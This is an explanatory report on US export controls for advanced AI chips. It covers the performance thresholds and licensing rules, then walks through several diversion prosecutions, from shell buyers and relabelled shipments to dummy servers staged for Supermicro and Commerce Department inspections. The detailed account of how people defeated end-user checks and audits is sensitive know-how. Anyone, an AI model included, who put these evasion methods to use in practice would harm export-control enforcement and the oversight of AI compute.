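# Chip diversion through intermediaries and what it means for hardware-based AI controls

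## The export rules, the supply chain and the place of intermediaries

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a government licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and later rules extended the requirement to other countries and to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need a licence, and for which destinations, buyers and uses. BIS restricts the chips for military reasons. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories, it argued that advanced AI would help China design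 weapons and plan military operations, and that China could not build such AI without these chips.

Restricted chips have reached China anyway. The same officials conceded that their controls "have not entirely prevented the diversion" of chips, and described persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that the EAR forbid, after a sale that looked lawful. An intermediary is a party between the chip's seller and its real user: a reseller, a shell company, a data-centre operator, or a stand-in chip designer at a factory. When a sale goes through an intermediary, the seller's paperwork can be in order even though the rules exclude the end user, the party that finally holds and operates the chip.

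### Which chips need a licence

BIS controls chips based on performance, not brand. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The rate is doubled because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Chip makers already count both when they quote a speed in teraflops, so in practice TPP is teraflops times bits.

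Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from the company's Hopper generation, makes a convenient example. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a briefing from a data-centre contractor, it reaches 989.5 teraflops on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its score stays the same. The formula includes the number of bits so that a chip can't raise its score by using less precise numbers.

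The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and the H200 has more than three times that. They also apply to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", or performance per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many smaller chips.

BIS adopted this form of the test in October 2023. The first version, a year earlier, also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the TPP of earlier chips but had slower links. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models and changed the test.

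The BIS Entity List instead names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, including Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

### Which destinations and owners

The 2022 rule covered China, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, lists of countries that raise national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns; China is in D:5. Since November 2023, an exporter has also needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, but it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce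 the rule.

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were on none of the country lists, and several of the best-known diversion cases involve them. Until late 2026 an exporter could in practice ship restricted chips to an ordinary company there without a licence, so no licensing officer reviewed the order beforehand. A false account of who the buyer was, or who owned it, could be enough to obtain the chips.

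That changed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on chips going to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil, where the agency saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), buyers with a US parent company are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers, for the first time, data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. From 2009 until this rule, BIS had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

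### Licensed sales to China since December 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review licence applications to export the strongest chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant gave a compelling reason not to. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review. The H200 is well below the TPP limit, while the MI325X, at 20,800, is just below it.

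The conditions are heavy:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order and take no foundry capacity from American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, so that no barred party uses the chips over a network, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries.

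The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from a third country and sales to Chinese-owned firms outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. H200s for China therefore went through the United States, where, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the government could collect its 25% as a tariff.

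On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing loosened its own block on imports in August, and the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* places those chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

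Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that shipments had ended, and her forecast included no further licensed sales, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Licensed H200 sales to China were therefore substantial for a few months at most, and chips above the TPP limit never had a lawful route.

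### From designer to data centre

Several companies handle a chip before anyone uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuit. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, etches it onto silicon wafers; TSMC of Taiwan is the largest. The foundry or a separate contractor, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), then cuts the wafers into individual pieces called dies and packages one or more of them with fast memory to make a finished processor. A server maker mounts the processors in machines, which go to a data centre whose operator may use them itself or rent them out.

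*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's products reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through the distribution trade, in which a few large firms, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply small resellers scattered around the world. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer.

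Nvidia or the server maker usually loses track of a chip once it reaches a reseller. The company knows whom it sold to and may have a document naming an end user, but after one or two resales it depends on what strangers choose to report. BIS can read the details that exporters file electronically for each shipment, but these filings record what has left the country and don't show which chips are in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping duty in the EAR does not cover inventory logs. BIS requires those logs only from a special class of pre-approved data centres, which must also report twice a year.

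In a statement quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a recipe for failure" because the company gives diverted systems no service or support. Withholding support raises the cost of a diverted server, but it gives Nvidia no information about where the server is.

Earlier in the supply chain, a foundry may be unable to tell whether a chip it makes exceeds the control threshold. Its contract with the designer, who is its customer, may forbid it to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway. If an outsourced packaging company (OSAT) packages the chip, the foundry never sees the finished product, which may exceed the threshold even if the die alone seemed not to. BIS described these difficulties in its January 2025 rule and responded by requiring foundries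 to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless the designer or packager qualifies as trustworthy. At the other end of the chain, the owner of a rented machine in a data centre may know little about the firm behind a customer account.

### What a seller must know

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what resellers do with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. The word has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that diversion is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

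In practice, the standard depends on red flags, which are signs of possible diversion that oblige a seller to inquire before shipping. BIS's guidance has long listed examples such as a customer who will not discuss the end use, an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, or a freight-forwarding company as the final destination. In 2023 it added one for foundries, an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A seller that sees a red flag must investigate the end use, the end user and the destination. If doubt remains, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. It may not "self-blind" by deliberately avoiding unwelcome information.

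The prohibition on self-blinding matters because know-your-customer (KYC) checks cost money and can lose the seller a sale. In these checks, the seller asks who the buyer is, who owns it and whether its order makes sense. Some sellers check anyway. In a case US authorities brought in March 2026, three men allegedly used faked end-user certificates and sham buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million, according to court records. The authorities say one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, Gerut reports.

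A red flag can put a seller on notice only if the seller can see it. A manufacturer two resales away from a sham buyer may have accurate paperwork from an honest distributor and no reason to investigate. Foreign resellers of US-controlled chips are also liable under the EAR, but enforcing the rules against them is harder. BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, while a criminal case needs an indictment and, for a defendant abroad, extradition. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. About five-sixths of it came from Applied Materials and Cadence, in cases about manufacturing equipment and design technology rather than resold AI chips. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls.

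### Where, who and what for

Verifying compliance requires finding out where a chip is, who holds it and what it is used for. Avellar and Grunewald organise their survey of verification methods around these three questions, which are worth keeping separate because a chip can pass on one and fail on another. A server in a Malaysian data centre may be at the location given in its export papers but belong to a company with a Chinese parent. Or a genuine Malaysian company may own the server and rent all of its computing power to a Chinese customer.

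Different checks apply to a chip's location, its user and its use. Location can be checked through shipping documents, inspections, and a newer method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers at known places. KYC checks on the user can uncover hidden ownership before a sale but cannot follow the chip afterwards. To check use, a seller can compare the declared purpose with the customer's real business, and an auditor can examine how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to whom. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection and reply-timing as highly effective, and rate no check on users or uses above medium. Since 2023 BIS has moved its rules from location towards ownership and use, where these ratings suggest the available checks are weakest. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

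Hardware-based controls would build some of the checking into the chip. An on-chip mechanism is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware that proves a fact about the chip or limits what it can do. Attestation, for instance, proves a chip's identity cryptographically, using a secret key held inside the chip. Reply-timing is the mechanism closest to use because it relies on attestation features that chips already have, but it offers little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, before it goes into service.

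## Court cases against resellers and shell buyers

Criminal cases give the most detailed view of how a chip passes from a lawful-looking sale to a forbidden user, because investigators can obtain the buyers' messages, bank transfers and shipping papers. Since August 2025, the US Justice Department has announced at least five cases against resellers and shell companies that bought or tried to buy Nvidia hardware for customers in China. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have brought similar charges. Two larger US prosecutions are different in kind. In one, which involves Super Micro servers, conspirators allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. In the other, prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers on behalf of the cloud company Megaspeed, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

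How much a case establishes depends on the stage it has reached. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the facts in the plea agreement, but the admission binds nobody else. A criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement, and a grand jury that approves an indictment hears only the prosecution. The public record in the five reseller cases is mostly complaints and indictments, and therefore mostly allegation. The main exception is a detailed guilty plea in Houston. There may be others. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that five prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it doesn't say which defendants the judgments or the ruling involved.

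Court files also cover only the schemes that somebody noticed. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the Houston scheme made him wonder how many more like it there were. The files can't be used to count undetected schemes, but they are much better evidence of how the schemes worked.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his Houston company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both chips are above the licensing threshold. The total includes failed attempts, so it does not show how many chips reached China.

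Hao Global was a shell company. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said it had "virtually no assets or resources" and that Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million in wire transfers that led back to China (KEDT 2025). According to The Wire China's account of the plea agreement, two unnamed Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in several Asian countries, and Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips.

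He bought them from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In October 2024 he ordered 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's American compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

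Lenovo's know-your-customer check should have stopped this sale. A company with no visible business was spending nearly $11 million on data-centre hardware, and BIS has long told sellers to question orders that do not fit the buyer. Because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence, no official had reason to review it. Lenovo's check was the only safeguard, and Hsu got past it with a false answer. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the survey of verification methods, thought the company still had to ask itself whether it should have done better due diligence. Lenovo did not say in its statement what evidence of an end user it had asked Hsu for.

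Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. On 15 January 2025 it wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The boards held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. Hsu again gave a false end user, this time an AI company in Thailand. Fortune Global belongs on paper to one individual, but The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen logistics firm, Shengda, controls it. Someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and a supplier's regulatory filing described the company as a Shengda subsidiary. The link has not been proved, and Lenovo could hardly have found it, since Fortune Global was not its customer.

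When Hsu tried to export the first 32 of these boards through Atlanta in February 2025, BIS agents detained them. Hsu kept his supplier but routed later chips through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that a group led by Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small New York IT business, disguised the chips there. Gong allegedly used a group chat of 20 to 30 people to send workers to the right warehouse and have them cover Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Investigators counted five shipments handled this way. The exporters declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

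At this point the remaining check was the export filing, which depends on the exporter's own description of the goods. An officer has little reason to open a box declared as adapters bound for Canada, and the label would have misled anyone who opened one and checked nothing else.

The scheme ended because BIS agents were tipped off in early May 2025 that pallets of Nvidia chips were sitting in a New Jersey warehouse on their way to China. Two days later they sent in an undercover agent, and soon afterwards they quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought the chips had been stolen, and somebody connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan then allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips before payment. Yuan is co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre contractor. Prosecutors say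 he agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China, and that he discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release the goods. Agents watched the inspection on surveillance cameras. An affiliate of the group wired the ransom to a government account, and when three lorries came for the chips, BIS detained the goods.

Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant came forward "out of the goodness of their heart", and argued that BIS should be able to pay for such reports, which a bill in Congress would allow. Hsu may have been only one of the warehouse group's suppliers. Pallets from a Massachusetts vendor reached the same New Jersey site, and the charges against Gong in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) cover conduct from November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order.

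Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. He faced up to ten years on the smuggling charge and five on the export charge, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and are due to face a jury in Houston.

President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China has complicated their trial. He announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day prosecutors announced the case, so the government was prosecuting people over a chip it had just decided to license. In a Houston chip-smuggling case that appears to be theirs, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications about those sales. The order in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team, according to Bloomberg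 Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. In the same article, Liz Cannon, who once supervised export-control prosecutions at the Justice Department, suggested that a licensing officer might have to testify that Trump's remarks had not changed the rules at the time. Hoyt withdrew the demand in June 2026, in the same order that postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

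### The Tampa property company

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida announced an indictment of four people, Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Jing Chen and a man named Li, over a scheme that allegedly ran from September 2023. US Attorney Greg Kehoe called Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li owned, "a complete front" for the scheme, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Despite its name, the firm never took part in a property transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

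Ho, Chen and Li allegedly found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. Raymond's electronics business in Alabama was one of the suppliers. Fortune (2025), drawing on the indictment, reported that the group sent 400 A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100, to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. The chips went through Malaysia and Thailand, where other front companies received them. Law enforcement disrupted two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of about 50 separate H200s.

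A property firm buying data-centre chips is close to a textbook red flag. But the red-flag system relies on sellers who want to obey the law, and prosecutors say that Raymond supplied the chips knowing where they would go. If so, the last seller who could have questioned the sale was whoever had sold to Raymond, and to that vendor an Alabama electronics company's order would have looked ordinary. The declared destinations, Malaysia and Thailand, would not have raised suspicion either, because exporting the chips there did not then require a licence.

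These remain charges. A year after the indictment EconoTimes still described the account of Janford as the prosecutors' allegation.

### Freight forwarders as customers

ALX Solutions, of El Monte near Los Angeles, allegedly smuggled chips to China almost entirely without a sham end user. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded the company shortly after the October 2022 controls took effect, and prosecutors accuse them of exporting chips to China without a licence from then until July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* describes one shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 before it, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other businesses and have no use for AI processors. Officials valued the exports at tens of millions of dollars,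 and The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips as the company* reported that they included hundreds of H100s.

None of the companies that supposedly received the goods ever paid ALX. Payments came instead from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. This mismatch is strong evidence of diversion, but seeing it requires both the export filings and the bank records, and normally nobody has both before an investigation begins. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the country, as EconoTimes notes. Prosecutors say ALX also put a false description on the December 2024 consignment.

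Agents searched the company's office and found messages on Geng's and Yang's phones about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. If prosecutors have described the messages accurately, they would be strong evidence of knowledge, which the shipping records alone cannot prove. Neither defendant entered a plea at their first court appearance in August 2025, and the judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond.

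In October 2026 prosecutors from the same district brought a much larger case with a similar pattern. The FBI investigated Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer in nearby City of Industry, who faced a three-count indictment for smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026; Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents naming acceptable end users, and re-exported them to China. Between January and October 2024 two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million.

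In one transaction described in the indictment, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, roughly $280,000 each, and sent them through Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors in the other reseller cases have not claimed that the Chinese government was the end user.

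Unlike Hao Global and Janford, EarthMade was a real computer reseller, with a website offering Supermicro-based servers and Nvidia parts, so suppliers checking it had no obvious mismatch to notice. They would have had to ask about its customers, and according to prosecutors, they would have received false documents in reply. The warning sign was in EarthMade's receipts, where the biggest payers were shipping companies.

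### The Thai orders that failed

In the Georgia case, the sellers' checks worked. Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta are accused of ordering 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes how the order failed.

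English placed the order in October 2023 with a Californian hardware company that prosecutors do not name. Of the 750 servers, 600 contained controlled chips. He signed a certificate that none would go to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million in advance. The seller still had to carry out a compliance review. While arranging it, English asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai buyer to be on the list. The next month the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user itself but could not, and the sale never went through.

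In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with the same seller, using the name of a second Thai company. He asked for 500 servers and signed another end-user certificate, but that order also failed.

Prosecutors do not say which inquiry was decisive, and luck played a part because the conspirators themselves brought a Chinese company to the compliance staff's attention. The chip maker's attempt to contact the end user did not depend on such carelessness, though, and is the step most comparable to Operation Gatekeeper. A year later, Hsu also named a Thai company as his end user, and Lenovo agreed to release 32 baseboards on that basis. BIS caught those boards at the airport, whereas the order in the Georgia case never reached a warehouse.

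The defendants' messages, if a court accepts them, show that they did not take the paperwork seriously. In June 2023, Kelly wrote that the supplier wanted more information about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked the material weeks earlier. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message recruiting partners to act as go-betweens for customers in China. Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because it would attract the government's attention, then added that mere talk could not be evidence against them.

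Police arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. This was more than two years after the seller pointed out the Chinese company on the email thread. All three are charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls, and they are presumed innocent under US law.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so in February 2025 its prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The following month K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He also said the investigation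 had begun with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors told the court that the transactions came to about $390 million, and the court adjourned the case in 2025 while police gathered evidence.

An American prosecutor must show that a chip went, or was meant to go, where the EAR forbade it, and that the exporter knew. Because the Singapore charge is fraud, a false statement to Dell or Super Micro about the end user may be enough to convict, even if nobody ever finds the servers. A conviction there would therefore establish that the buyers lied, but not that Chinese firms got the chips. The safeguard that failed was an end-user statement like the one Hsu gave Lenovo, but Singapore treats the supplier as the victim of the false statement.

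Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H200, had entered China, according to EconoTimes. Most of the American cases do not specify how many machines arrived.

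## The Supermicro case and the staged inspections

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw of deceiving the compliance staff of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), the Californian server maker he helped found in 1993. In the reseller cases, the people accused of deceiving a manufacturer's compliance staff were outside buyers. Liaw sat on Supermicro's board and ran business development when he was charged. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, and prosecutors have not charged the company, but it confirmed the same day that all three men were associated with it.

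Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive. Most of the detail below, including the account of the inspections, is therefore alleged by prosecutors. Unlike the reseller cases, this one involved inspections of the goods after delivery. There were two, and the defendants allegedly prepared fake servers for both.

### The orders and the route

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. Rather than sell to those customers, the two allegedly told executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips, all of them controlled. Supermicro assembled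 many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence for the exports to China.

Company-1 is OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm behind Thailand's national AI effort, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). They also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (Quartz, 2026). If Company-1 is Thai, the legality of the sales depended on whether it really was the end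 user, and the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false documents to make it appear that it was.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, enough to make it one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026). The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 ordered, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors have quantified the diversion only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, about a fifth of the two-year total, allegedly went to China. They describe the overall quantity only as massive.

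They have not published a count of servers either. James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The dollar figures suggest a larger number. At $280,000 each, roughly the price in the EarthMade indictment, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers and $2.5 billion about 9,000. These are rough estimates because prices vary a good deal with the chip.

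### Deceiving the compliance staff

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

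Asking whether the buyer had space was a good question, because billions of dollars' worth of servers need a site with power and cooling, and few front companies have one. But the customer supplies the lease, so it has the same weakness as the end-user statement that Hsu gave Lenovo. Someone independent would have had to visit the building or call the landlord to check it.

The alleged inside help made that less likely. In the Georgia case, the seller's staff had no reason to protect the buyer, but at Supermicro, a sales manager and a director who far outranked the compliance staff allegedly vouched for Company-1. Brian Burke, a litigator who advises boards, told Gerut that founders, senior managers and directors embody the "heart and mind" of a company, and that Liaw was all three.

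After the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor in 2024, a new director, Susie Giordano, reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted, although the alleged scheme was already under way. Gerut does not report whether any of the 11 were sales to Company-1, so the review may have missed the scheme because it covered other customers.

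After the indictment, the board began a second investigation, which ended in August 2026 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). Two independent directors, helped by outside lawyers and forensic accountants, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme or that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. Both findings can be true even if the prosecutors are right, because Liaw is no longer a manager and the banned users were allegedly Company-1's customers. Nobody has suggested that Company-1 itself was a banned buyer.

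Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, but released few details. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, had already argued in a March letter to stakeholders that the company was a victim of the scheme (Supermicro, 2026). Others are still looking into how widely the scheme was known. A federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, have demanded documents. Shareholders have sued, arguing that a former senior executive must have known about the sales, but no court has tested that claim (Morales, 2026, *Supermicro sued by shareholders*). *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the nine people charged in the separate Taiwanese case include two Supermicro employees and one from Nvidia.

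### What the inspectors saw

Supermicro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025, about three months after the busiest known weeks of shipments to China. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were gone by then, and that the defendants had put thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The Justice Department has published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

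One of the company's auditors apparently did not see even the replicas. According to Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun allegedly supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers while that auditor was away from the site at entertainment paid for by Company-1. All the evidence in that instance that the servers existed came from one of the people accused of removing them.

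The Commerce Department carried out the second inspection in December 2025. It was an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the declared location and used as declared. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the August replicas, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and boxes, and repacked the replicas in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

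An inspector in that warehouse could have seen Supermicro boxes at the expected address, containing objects that looked like servers and had serial number stickers. The stickers were presumably meant to match any list of exported machines the inspector had. Prosecutors have not said whether the stickers came from the real servers or were copies. Either way, a matching number would not have proved that the object was the exported server.

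The published accounts describe no test of the hardware, such as switching on a server, reading a serial number electronically, or getting a response from a chip. A non-working replica would have failed any of these tests. Opening a machine might also have exposed a replica, depending on how much of the inside the makers had copied, which prosecutors have not described.

An inspector might settle for checking labels because the servers were supposedly in storage, and an AI server needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse provides. To see one running, the inspector would have to have it moved or come back after it was installed. But the storage was itself suspicious. Company-1 had claimed to have data-centre space, yet months after delivery thousands of expensive machines were apparently still in boxes. A buyer may have an innocent explanation, such as waiting for an electricity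 connection, but it would have been reasonable to ask to see some of the servers working before accepting it.

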